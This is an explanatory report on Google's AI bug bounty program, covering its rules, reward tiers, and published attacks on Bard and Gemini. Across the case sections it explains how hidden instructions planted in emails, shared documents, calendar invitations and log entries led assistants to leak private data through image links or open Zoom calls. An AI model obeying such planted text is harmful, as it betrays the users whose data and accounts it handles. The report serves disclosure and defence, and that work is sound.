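# Google's bug bounty for generative AI: the AI Vulnerability Reward Program

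## What the program is and how it began

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, or AI VRP, pays outside researchers who privately report security flaws in the company's AI products, such as its Gemini assistant. Google opened it as a separate program on 6 October 2025. For two years before that, Google handled reports about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) through an older program for product misuse. Google has run bug bounties since 2010.

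### How a bug bounty works

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes a list of the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. A researcher who finds such a flaw reports it privately. The company's security engineers then triage the report, which means they check that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it, and assess how much harm it could do. If the report is valid, the company fixes the flaw and pays a reward, and the researcher can publish an account of the finding.

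In its general VRP rules, Google tells researchers to attack only their own accounts and to describe a workable attack, since a flaw that no attacker could exploit will rarely earn a reward. Only the first person to report a flaw qualifies. Google asks researchers to report a problem as soon as they suspect it, without investigating further to prove its severity. The reward panel determines the worst plausible outcome itself, and Google says it routinely pays more for good reports from researchers who missed the full impact.

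Google pledges to respond promptly and fix flaws within a sensible time, and in return asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish them. Researchers who pass a flaw to a broker usually forfeit the reward. Google has full discretion over payment and can cancel the program at any time, so researchers have no right to a reward, though they can submit new information if they disagree with the panel's decision.

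### The flaw that comes with an AI assistant

Suppose an AI assistant can search a user's mailbox and send messages, and the user asks it to summarize their newest email. The email is from a stranger and contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest bank statement and forward it to a given address. The user can't see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may follow it.

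The attack exploits a weakness in the model and requires no stolen password or fault in the conventional software. When the assistant fetches the email, its contents join the user's request in a single prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, explains that current models do not perfectly separate instructions they should trust from data they should not. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), by two Google security staff, had earlier described a milder, hypothetical version in which a mail service uses a language model to detect phishing. The phisher adds an invisible paragraph telling the model to classify the message as legitimate. The victim never sees the paragraph, so the phisher loses nothing if the trick fails. In that example the damage is limited to a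 wrong label, but if the model can also send mail or edit files, the same trick can move private data or change an account.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, and the model follows them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as typical examples of such material. In direct prompt injection, a person types the instructions into their own session to make the model break its rules. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has trained it to refuse, and people usually type it in directly.

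Google's rules on what the program pays for depend heavily on whether an attack harms someone other than the attacker. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session is both attacker and user, whereas an attack on a mailbox owner who only asked for a summary of their email has a separate victim.

Indirect prompt injection is difficult to fix completely. It resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field on a website. In June 2023, Google suggested that organizations adapt the defenses web developers have long used against SQL injection, such as cleaning and limiting input. Those defenses help, but they have not eliminated the vulnerability. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

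Google keeps using a report about prompt injection for longer than a report about a broken web page. According to Gavish, who works on Google's generative AI security team, staff reproduce the attack, check it for duplicates, sort it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. They add it to a catalog that also holds attacks found by Google's own testers and attacks that other people have made public. Engineers can respond quickly with a fixed rule, such as one that strips suspicious links or makes the assistant ask before it acts. They then use software to generate variants of the attack, and retrain both the filters and Gemini on the larger set. Gavish reported that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gave no figure, so it is hard to judge how much the outside reports contribute.

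### From web bugs to AI, 2010 to 2023

Google started paying for reports of flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010. On 1 November, it extended the offer to its web properties, including YouTube and the social network Orkut, as Prince reported in *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications* (2010). Mein (2012) recalled in *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research* that most colleagues had guessed there would be around 10 valid reports in the first week, but 43 reports came in. By February 2012, more than 200 people had reported over 1,100 legitimate issues, of which 730 qualified for a reward.

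Mein added that the vast majority of the early reporters had never sent Google a bug before it offered money. Google had already been thanking researchers on a public credits page. The publicity around the launch may have drawn some of the newcomers, but payment seems to have attracted people who had not reported bugs for public credit alone.

Google later added programs for particular products and problems, including the Abuse VRP, which covers harmful misuse of product features. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that must be closed, from an abuse risk, which often comes with the feature itself and calls for guardrails. The risk from an assistant that reads emails from strangers fits the second description fairly well, which may be part of why AI reports came under this program in 2023.

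Three documents from the summer of 2023 led up to the program. The earliest was the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), Google's published guidance on the risks to AI systems and the controls against them. Google released it on 8 June, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). Google describes it as the public version of a framework it uses internally. Its six broad elements include constant testing and the extension of ordinary security protections to AI systems. In the launch announcement, Google also promised to expand its bounties to reward research on AI safety and security.

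In July came the report by Fabian and Crisp on Google's AI Red Team. A red team is a group that plays the attacker against its own organization. The term comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Google's team takes attacks from academic research and tries them on real Google products, because an attack that looks harmless on a model in isolation can be catastrophic when the product around the model has access to sensitive data. The report listed six types of attack that the team considered most realistic:

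- prompt attacks, which include both kinds of prompt injection;
- training data extraction, where the attacker gets a model to repeat private text it learned from;
- backdooring, where the attacker alters a model so that a secret trigger changes its output;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model misjudge them, such as a doctored photo that gets past a safety filter;
- data poisoning, where the attacker plants material in the training data;
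- exfiltration, meaning theft of the model itself.

Fabian and Crisp called red teaming "only one tool in the SAIF toolbox," and the bounty is another. SAIF itself sets out the risks and matches each one with controls. Google's red team can rehearse attacks that need access to internal systems, such as tampering with a model's files, and can test whether Google's defenders notice. The bounty invites attacks from people outside Google, who far outnumber any internal team and start with the public product, as a real outside attacker would.

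The third document is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including Google. The Biden administration announced the commitments on 21 July 2023. The fourth reads "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities." To meet it, companies could set up bounties, contests or prizes "to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors," or include AI systems "in their existing bug bounty programs."

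Google took the second option. This mattered because "unsafe behaviors" could easily include a chatbot giving dangerous advice, while an existing bug bounty already has a settled idea, drawn from computer security, of what counts as a bug.

The pledge was also weaker than it sounds. It covered "systems within scope," and a note on scope limited any commitment about particular models to those more powerful than everything then on the market. On a strict reading, it did not apply to the products Google was already selling. The Associated Press pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the text also did not settle who would enforce it. Almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, judged that few of the signatories had met this commitment. Google had moved faster, but it had announced its plan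 six weeks before the White House event, so the pledge was probably only part of the reason.

The expansion came on 26 October 2023. Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, presented it as a follow-up to the White House pledge and to an August event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where thousands of outsiders had probed AI models for faults. Google (2023) published the first criteria for AI reports in a companion post and credited the red team's list as their basis. Five of the headings in the criteria cover the red team's six attack types, with backdooring and data poisoning combined under one heading. Google was asking outsiders to look for what its own red team had already found plausible, though it also accepted reports of other flaws that met its general standard for a security or abuse issue.

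### A program of its own, 2025

AI reports stayed in the Abuse VRP for two years. On 6 October 2025, Google moved them into the new AI VRP, which has one set of rules for both security and abuse. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, said the main reason was to make clear to researchers which AI issues were in scope. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives the same reason. Google already paid for reports of AI flaws, so the change was mostly to rules and organization.

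Kotsovinos and Flynn announced two other things in the same post. One was SAIF 2.0, which extends the framework to AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. SAIF's central risk map, Google's *SAIF Map*, divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and shows where each risk enters and which controls could stop it. The 2025 version adds a second map for agents and three principles: an agent should have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe.

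Google's *Focus on Agents* recommends that an agent get the user's approval before it changes data or acts on the user's behalf. In the mailbox example, this would give the user a chance to stop the bank statement from being sent. The paper also recommends that an agent hold only the permissions its current task requires, and a tool summarizing an email doesn't need permission to send one. Logs of the agent's actions would let someone reconstruct the attack afterwards. None of these controls depends on the model detecting that the hidden line is a trick, which models do unreliably.

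Google has also donated the map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry forum. Google and other companies launched the coalition in July 2024, as Adkins and Venables announced in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (2024). *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), a press release from OASIS Open, the standards body that hosts the coalition, dates the donation to 16 September 2025, three weeks before the AI VRP opened. The coalition, whose sponsors include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, took on updating the map. A shared map gives companies common names for flaws, but it does not oblige them to pay for reports.

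The other announcement was CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs security flaws in software. It traces a flaw to its root cause, writes a patch, and runs automated checks that the patch works and breaks nothing else. Google built it because people alone will struggle to keep up with repairs as AI gets better at finding flaws. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers reviewed every patch before submission. CodeMender works on program code, so it doesn't directly fix a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

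A year later, in October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its separate bounty for open-source software because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google had warned in March about reports of bugs that AI tools had made up (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Although the open-source bounty is separate from the AI VRP, any bounty needs skilled people to triage reports, and a false report now takes almost no effort to write.

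## Which AI flaws Google pays for and which it excludes

Google pays for an AI flaw if an attacker could use it to harm someone else or to take something Google protects, such as the inner workings of a model. It doesn't pay people for getting a chatbot to misbehave in their own session. Google introduced this distinction in October 2023 and kept it when it rewrote the rules two years later.

### The 2023 criteria

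Google grouped AI flaws under five types of attack and attached conditions to each. For prompt attacks, it accepted injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account or something in it. It also accepted injections into tools whose output is used to make decisions that directly affect victims. Those tools seem to include the mail service in Fabian and Crisp's example, where a hidden paragraph gets a phishing email past the filter. Google excluded jailbreaks and false statements in the researcher's own session.

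Google paid for training data extraction only if the model repeated its training text word for word and the text contained sensitive information that wasn't public. It paid for model manipulation, which covers backdoors and poisoned training data, only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data, for example by deleting their files. A backdoor that only made the model produce insults would therefore earn nothing.

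Google lists the adversarial examples from its red team's list under the heading "adversarial perturbation." It wanted these attacks to work reliably and defeat a security control. An altered photo that fools a safety filter could qualify, but one that makes a model mistake a cat for a dog would not.

Model theft counted only if the researcher extracted the exact architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a confidential model. Google excluded approximate copies, though a rival might find one valuable. This may be because people can make such a copy by asking a model many ordinary questions and training another model on the answers, which is hard to call a security flaw.

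All five sets of conditions involve either a victim's account or data, or an asset such as secret training text, model weights or a security filter. A jailbreak in the researcher's own session affects none of these. It could still hurt someone, for instance if the model explains how to make a poison and the user then makes it, but Google's conditions don't cover victims outside the product. Google partly addressed this by excluding harmful uses that are already possible with other tools, such as getting a dangerous answer that is already online. That is a reasonable ground for ignoring most jailbreaks. It doesn't apply to dangerous answers that nobody could find elsewhere, but Google excluded those too if the researcher got them by jailbreaking their own session.

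Until October 2025, rewards for abuse-related flaws ran from $100 to $13,337. Under its Abuse VRP rules, Google rated each attack high, medium or low for impact and for probability. Impact depended on the possible harm and the number of users at risk. The probability rating was lower if the attacker needed access to the victim's device or the victim was likely to notice. An attack rated high on both could earn the maximum, while one rated low on both earned only public credit.

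### The 2025 rules and what they pay

The AI VRP counts an issue as AI-related only if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary web bug on the Gemini site would presumably still go to the general VRP. Researchers must verify the flaw themselves and explain the threat in plain language.

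The program has eight categories. The descriptions below follow SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the $5,000 limits come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
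| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's sensitive information without their approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google-branded page that other users see, with no warning that a user supplied it | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's confidential parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
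| Access control bypass | Gets at data that should be out of reach, with limited security impact | Under $5,000 |
| Unauthorized product use | Turns on server-side features without permission | Under $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops a product from working for someone else | Under $5,000 |

The reward also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier includes the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes the developer tool AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. Most other AI features are in a third tier. Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of a rogue action in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. For data exfiltration, it pays up to $15,000 in either of these tiers and $10,000 in the third.

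Suppose a researcher shows that a hidden line in an email can make Gemini change a stranger's Gmail settings. This is a rogue action in a flagship product, so the base reward is up to $20,000. According to the launch post, as quoted in VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*, Google adjusts rewards for quality and novelty as it does in the general VRP, up to a maximum of $30,000. Under Google's general rules of February 2025, an exceptional report earned 1.5 times the standard amount, a good one the standard amount and a poor one half. An exceptional report had to propose a fix and analyze the root cause. At those rates, the Gmail report would earn $30,000, $20,000 or $10,000. The top figure matches the advertised maximum, though Google may now combine the quality and novelty adjustments differently.

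The rewards in the general rules also indicate how serious Google considers these attacks. In February 2025, a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in a page the victim has open, earned up to $20,000 on Google's most critical sites and $15,000 on the next tier. Rogue actions earned the same amounts. A flaw that exposed especially sensitive personal data directly from a critical service earned $50,000, more than three times the top base reward for AI data exfiltration.

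Google may pay similar rewards for rogue actions and cross-site scripting because both work through one logged-in victim's session, while a server flaw can expose every user at once. That comparison probably understates the severity of prompt injection slightly, since an attacker can send the same email to a million people.

Google seems not to have changed the scope of the AI program in 2026. At DEF CON that year, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo still described it in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)* as a bounty for security flaws and specific abuse risks. Google did change its Chrome program, where it began to phase out some bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions, SecurityWeek reported.

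Kotheimer and Di Bartolo also clarified that Google pays for data exfiltration and rogue actions that result from *indirect* prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine had muddled this point in 2025 by reporting that prompt injections were out of scope. Prompt injection is a method of attack, and Google pays for what an attacker achieves with it, so a researcher who only shows that a model followed a strange instruction hasn't yet shown any harm.

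### The case for excluding jailbreaks

Google excludes jailbreaks, direct prompt injections, false statements and alignment issues, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. It treats all of these as content issues, meaning problems in a model's output rather than security breaches. It told researchers that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues," according to SecurityWeek, and directed them to each product's feedback function.

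Part of Kotsovinos and Flynn's argument is that fixing content problems takes long-term safety training across the whole model. One successful jailbreak doesn't help much with that, because if engineers block its exact wording, the user can rephrase it. Engineers need to see what many successful attempts have in common.

But the same is true of indirect prompt injection, which Google does pay for. Google's staff already retrain Gemini on variants of those attacks, as Gavish described, and they could do the same with jailbreaks. Engineers can also contain both problems without retraining, for example by making the assistant ask before it sends an email or by filtering a model's answers. The difficulty of repair therefore doesn't separate the two cases very well.

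Google also wants its rewards to be timely. If the company can only judge a jailbreak after comparing it with hundreds of others, the researcher may wait months for a decision. Google could avoid this by paying once staff have reproduced the jailbreak, even if no one has fixed it. It already accepts some delay in other programs. It warns people who report abuse risks that assessment can take more than a week, because staff have to work out how a real attacker would behave.

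Setting a reward for a dangerous answer is the harder problem. A reward panel can estimate the damage from a stolen bank statement, but for a dangerous answer it would have to decide how dangerous the answer is and whether someone could have found it with a search engine anyway. It would also have to decide whether a reworded jailbreak is a new discovery, since only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Google could write rules for these decisions, but they would be much vaguer than its rules for account changes, and researchers would have more to dispute.

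Kotsovinos and Flynn said in-product feedback records the user's context and the model version, which the safety teams need to diagnose problems. A bounty form could also ask for these. But in-product feedback has an advantage for reporting false statements, because anyone who sees one can report it immediately, without security skills.

It is a poor substitute for a bounty for someone who has spent a week constructing a jailbreak. Offering money for web bugs in 2010 seems to have brought Google many first-time reporters. If jailbreakers respond the same way, Google is missing reports from people who could have found serious problems.

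The best reason to exclude jailbreaks is probably that so many are possible. People can translate a forbidden request, put it inside a story or split it across several messages, and there may be no end to the variations. Paying for each one could cost almost any amount. Google could limit the cost by paying only for methods that work on many forbidden questions, or by setting a fixed budget, so this is a stronger argument against an unlimited offer than against any offer at all.

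The suspension of product reports to Google's open-source bounty took effect on 1 October 2026. Invalid submissions had swamped both the projects' maintainers and Google's engineers, according to Markovic. Keverenge added that Google's warning in March had also mentioned bugs too minor to matter.

The AI VRP stayed open. Google still accepts open-source reports about the supply chain (the steps by which software is built and distributed) and has promised news about the suspended part of the open-source program in the first quarter of 2027. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, noted that flaws closely linked to AI products already go to the AI VRP, and that Google encouraged researchers to try its other programs in the meantime. Some of the surge in reports may therefore move to the AI program.

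This is good evidence that automated tools can overwhelm a bounty, but jailbreaks would cause a somewhat different problem. Reviewers of open-source code lost time finding out that reports were wrong. Staff can usually check a jailbreak quickly by running the prompt and reading the answer. In a flood of jailbreak reports, most might be valid, and Google would owe money for them. Excluding jailbreaks also doesn't protect Google from junk reports, since the open-source bounty covered ordinary program code and still filled up with them.

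Google's choice of which AI flaws to include is common among AI vendors. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that addressed each flaw, 90% put model extraction in scope, 71% prompt injection, 27% jailbreaking and 17% hallucination (a model's false statements).

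Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving AI vendors. Most of the incidents concerned content that AI systems produced, while the vendors mostly asked for technical flaws. This suggests that bounties miss much of the harm that reaches the public. The comparison is biased, though, because the incidents come from a public database to which journalists, users and researchers contribute, and they can report an offensive answer more easily than a data theft that even the victim may never discover. The finding is a good reason for Google to take content problems seriously, but it doesn't show whether a bounty is the right way to do so.

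### Hard cases

In the earlier mailbox example, whether the behavior counts as a flaw depends on who wrote the instruction. An account owner who types "find my latest bank statement and forward it to this address" is using the assistant as intended. If a stranger hides the same words in an email and the assistant follows them, the result is data exfiltration, and reporting it could earn $15,000. The model may behave identically in both cases, so its output alone isn't enough to classify the flaw.

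A stranger might also persuade the owner to paste the instruction into the chat, which would make the owner a victim who helped carry out the attack. Under its general rules, Google reduces a reward if an attack needs significant help from the victim, and typically pays nothing if the victim is exceedingly unlikely to give that help. A report of this attack would probably earn little, even if the owner lost the same bank statement.

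Google's rule on system prompts is less clear. A system prompt is the text a developer gives a model before the user's first message, usually to set its role and rules. People often get models to repeat it. In 2023 Google put this in scope only if the extracted text contained sensitive information, and it had the same rule in March 2025. That fits the general test, since a prompt is worth protecting if it contains a password but not if it only tells the model to be polite. But researchers can't know what a prompt contains until they have extracted it, and it may be unclear whether a long list of internal instructions counts as sensitive.

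A public dispute over hidden characters tested which AI flaws Google would pay for. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers display, includes "tag" characters that are invisible on most screens but readable by a model. In a technique called ASCII smuggling, an attacker uses these characters to hide text inside an ordinary message. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* gives the example of a phone review that looks harmless but contains an invisible recommendation for a scam shop. When a model summarizes the reviews, it can pass the recommendation on to shoppers. The security company FireTail also tried the technique on calendar invitations. Vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* explains that the victim sees an event called "Meeting," while Gemini also reads the smuggled text.

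FireTail reported the problem on 18 September 2025, and Google declined to act. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reason, that the attack "can only result in social engineering," which means tricking a person into doing something harmful. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* confirms the refusal and names the researcher as Viktor Markopoulos.

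The AI VRP hadn't opened yet, so the 2023 criteria still applied. FireTail's injection was invisible to the victim, as Google required, but according to Google it only gave the victim false information and didn't change anything in their account. FireTail could have argued that a manipulated summary contributes to a decision that directly affects the victim, which the criteria also covered. The 2025 rules probably wouldn't have helped, because the phishing category covers web code planted on Google's pages, not misleading answers from an assistant.

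Google's decision is consistent with its test, but its reason is weaker than it looks, because the usual advice against social engineering is to read messages carefully, and careful reading doesn't reveal invisible text. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, so a defense was evidently practical, and Google could have added one even while declining to pay. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (January 2026) reported that a related trick, which hides text in emoji, still worked on Gemini and Grok, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's model.

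Google also doesn't pay for issues it already knows about. For an ordinary bug, this rule mostly prevents duplicate payments until engineers fix the bug. Indirect prompt injection has no complete fix, so in a sense Google always knows about it. Staff therefore have to decide whether each report shows a new attack or another example of an old one. They sort reports by technique and impact, so new wording alone probably doesn't make an attack count as new. Researchers can't see Google's internal catalog of attacks, so they may do the work before learning that a technique is already in it.

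## What researchers found and what Google paid

Most published attacks on Google's AI assistants begin with indirect prompt injection, as in the mailbox example. The attacker plants an instruction in a place such as a shared document or meeting title, and the assistant follows it by looking up something private, like the victim's latest email.

The attacker still can't see the email, because it is in the victim's session. Attackers commonly extract it with an image link. When a chatbot's reply contains an image, the victim's browser requests it from the address in the reply. If the model has written the email's text into an address on the attacker's server, the server receives that text with the request, without the victim clicking anything. An ordinary link can carry the same data but needs a click. A tool that opens web pages can send it without showing the victim anything unusual.

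Google can stop the attack by filtering out planted instructions before the model reads them, asking the user before the assistant uses a tool, or blocking the addresses that would carry the data away. Blocking addresses is probably the most dependable, because ordinary software can check an address. But it only prevents data theft, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who wants the assistant to delete a calendar event.

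### The first finds in Bard

In September 2023, Google connected Bard, the assistant it later renamed Gemini, to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. Within weeks, two groups of researchers used image links to extract private data.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, by the researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack that starts with a shared Google Doc. The document contained instructions for Bard to copy the first 20 words of the user's conversation into an image address. As a defense, Bard's web page let browsers load images only from listed sites, but the list included Google's own domains. Rehberger therefore used Google Apps Script, a service that lets people run small programs at a Google address, to receive the words and save them in another document.

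Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September, and Google confirmed the fix a month later. The list of allowed sites hadn't changed and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger guessed that Google was now filtering data out of image addresses. If so, the fix stopped Bard from leaking data through those addresses, but Bard could presumably still follow an instruction in a stranger's document. In a post also titled *Hacking Google Bard*, Willison called such attacks inevitable in any system that has access to private data and reads untrusted text.

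Roni Carta and Justin Gardner extracted emails in much the same way, according to Carta's *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (2024). Bard refused to answer when the image address was on the domain where Google's cloud customers host their servers, so they used a redirect on google.com and disguised part of the address. In Carta's account, the instruction is a prompt in Bard's chat, but a real attacker would also have had to plant it somewhere, as Rehberger did. Google paid $20,000 for the report, more than the $15,000 base maximum it later set for data exfiltration, plus a $1,337 bonus.

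Google's review of 2023 lists both finds under a bugSWAT event for products built on large language models (LLMs). Researchers applied for fewer than 20 places and could start in June. In August, Carta and three other hackers spent a day with Google's bounty team in a Las Vegas hotel suite, where engineers checked the source code to tell them whether an idea was worth pursuing. Google then extended the event to the end of September, which gave researchers time to target Bard's new access to Gmail.

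Other bugs found at the event had little to do with language models. Joseph Thacker, who also worked with Rehberger, discovered that Bard didn't check who owned an uploaded image. Someone who put the path of another user's image into their own request got a description of it, including any text it contained. This is an old kind of web flaw, but Bard's ability to read text in images made it more useful to an attacker.

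Carta's team also found that they could slow down part of Google Cloud's control panel by repeating a signature in a request, because the server checked every copy. With Google's permission, they sent a million copies, and the server took 109 seconds to answer, compared with under a second for ten copies. Google paid $1,000 for this bug, plus a $5,000 bonus for the coolest bug of the event. It paid another $1,000 after Thacker asked how Google produced the signatures and an engineer found that the secret key was an ordinary sentence written into the source code.

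Carta, Thacker and Gardner earned $50,000 between them, more than half of what Google paid for the whole AI products event. Carta itemized $28,337 of it, including $7,000 for conventional web security findings involving the control panel and the signing key.

### A leak from Gemini's sandbox

Carta and Gardner returned to Las Vegas in August 2024, and Google gave them early access to an unreleased version of Gemini. This version could run Python code in a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps the code away from Google's other systems. Escaping the sandbox could have earned them $100,000. Carta explained in *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (2025) that they instead looked for anything inside it that Google hadn't meant to expose.

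They found a 579-megabyte program file. The sandbox had no internet connection, so they made it print the file in pieces, which they reassembled on their own computer. The file contained internal Google code, which looked like a serious leak until Google's security team said it had approved that code for exposure before launch.

The file also contained definitions of internal data formats, which Google treats as highly confidential, including the categories it uses to classify user data. An automated step in building the program had added these definitions unnecessarily. They contained no user data, so the leak was less dramatic than the title of Carta's post suggests, but it helped the pair win the event's award for most valuable hacker. Carta didn't report a reward for it.

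The same build step could have exposed the same definitions in a program without AI. The pair's other idea, which was more specific to AI, was to inject instructions into the stage where Gemini plans its answer, hoping to get a sandbox with access to tools such as Google Flights. This sometimes worked, but Google's engineers found that the internal function the pair most wanted to reach wasn't available from that sandbox.

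### The Gemini Trifecta

By 2025, Google had made image links much harder to exploit. The security company Tenable found that Google had changed how Gemini displayed images from outside addresses, and that Gemini now redirected links through google.com and cut off suspicious replies. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws that remained despite these defenses.

One vulnerability was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains the logs of Google Cloud services to the people who run them. Anyone who visits a public web service can send it a line of text that identifies their browser, and the service records that line in its log. Tenable put an instruction in that line. When the mock victim asked Gemini to explain the log entry, Gemini included a phishing link in its answer. Google stopped making links in log summaries clickable, though an attacker's text can still enter the log.

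Tenable also attacked a version of Gemini that used people's search history to personalize its answers. A malicious website could add searches to a visitor's history, and Gemini then read the planted searches as instructions. An attacker could use this to make Gemini put the victim's saved information or location into a link, which the victim still had to click. Google withdrew the vulnerable model and strengthened its defenses against injected text, so the fix mainly addressed how the instructions got in.

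Tenable got Gemini's browsing tool to open a web address that contained the user's saved information, which sent the information to Tenable's server without the user clicking anything. Gemini had refused a plain request to do this, but its "Show thinking" feature revealed how it called the tool, and Tenable succeeded by writing a request in the same form. Google now blocks this method of sending data out when the instruction comes from indirect prompt injection.

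Tenable mentions no bounty for any of these flaws, so they can't be counted as finds that the program paid for. They still show that Google fixes problems that outside companies disclose.

### Attacks by calendar invitation

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), by researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, described 14 attacks on Gemini assistants through emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. In several attacks, the victim asked about upcoming meetings and Gemini read instructions planted in an invitation's title. When the victim later typed a common word such as "thanks," Gemini opened a Zoom call that showed the victim on camera, or sent the titles of their meetings to the attacker. Another attack opened the windows of a connected home.

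The attacks didn't always work. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides such attacks into stages, classifies the Zoom attack as spyware. It notes that the planted text takes effect only if Gemini retrieves it when the user asks about the calendar.

Nassi and colleagues reported the flaws through Google's bounty on 22 February 2025, more than seven months before the AI VRP opened. They didn't publish a reward. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defenses and later described three: classifiers to detect planted instructions, more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions, and stricter handling of web addresses. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical," although the researchers had filmed the attacks on their own accounts.

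The researchers rated each attack with a method they adapted from a standard for car cybersecurity. It combines the worst damage an attack could do with how likely the attack is. The likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, for factors such as the skill and equipment the attacker needs. They rated four attacks critical: filming the victim, opening the windows, stealing emails, and a worm that would spread by email. They rated two very high, four high, three medium and one low. The paper gives the share rated high or worse as 73%, though 10 of the 14 attacks is 71%.

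They also estimated that good defenses would reduce every risk to medium or lower. This estimate deserves less confidence than the original ratings, because they were assessing defenses they had proposed themselves, which only partly match what Google announced, and they didn't test them by attacking a defended assistant.

The estimate is also near the top of the "unlikely" range, which runs from 0.6 up to 1.2. With the defenses in place, the six scores average 1.17. The researchers assumed an attacker would then need a cluster of specialized processors. If a single server were enough, the average would rise to 1.33, the attacks would become "moderately likely," and the six most serious would be high risks again.

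### AI as the researcher's tool

In a prominent case from 2026, AI was the researcher's tool rather than the target. In *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000*, Brutecat described using AI to test more than 1,500 of Google's APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Brutecat had attended Google's bugSWAT in Mexico City in October 2025 and returned to hunting for Google bugs afterwards. The flaws were ordinary API flaws.

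TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026) reported that the work took under three months and that Google hadn't confirmed the total. If the total is right, one person earned more than half as much from conventional flaws as Google paid everyone for AI flaws in 2025. A skilled researcher who wants to make money may therefore have good reason to use AI to attack Google's older systems instead of attacking Gemini.

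### What the payments add up to

Google's published AI bounty figures cover different periods. The averages below are rough because Google gives most of its figures as "over" a round number.

| Event or period | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM bugSWAT, 2023 | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| First year of AI bounties, from October 2023 | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
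| AI bugSWAT in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| All AI flaws, 2025 | No total published | Over $890,000 | Unknown |

These rows can't simply be added together. Google's review of 2024 repeats the LLM bugSWAT figures from the year before, so it's easy to count the event twice. The $55,000 for the first year can't include the event's $87,000, but the 2025 total probably includes Tokyo.

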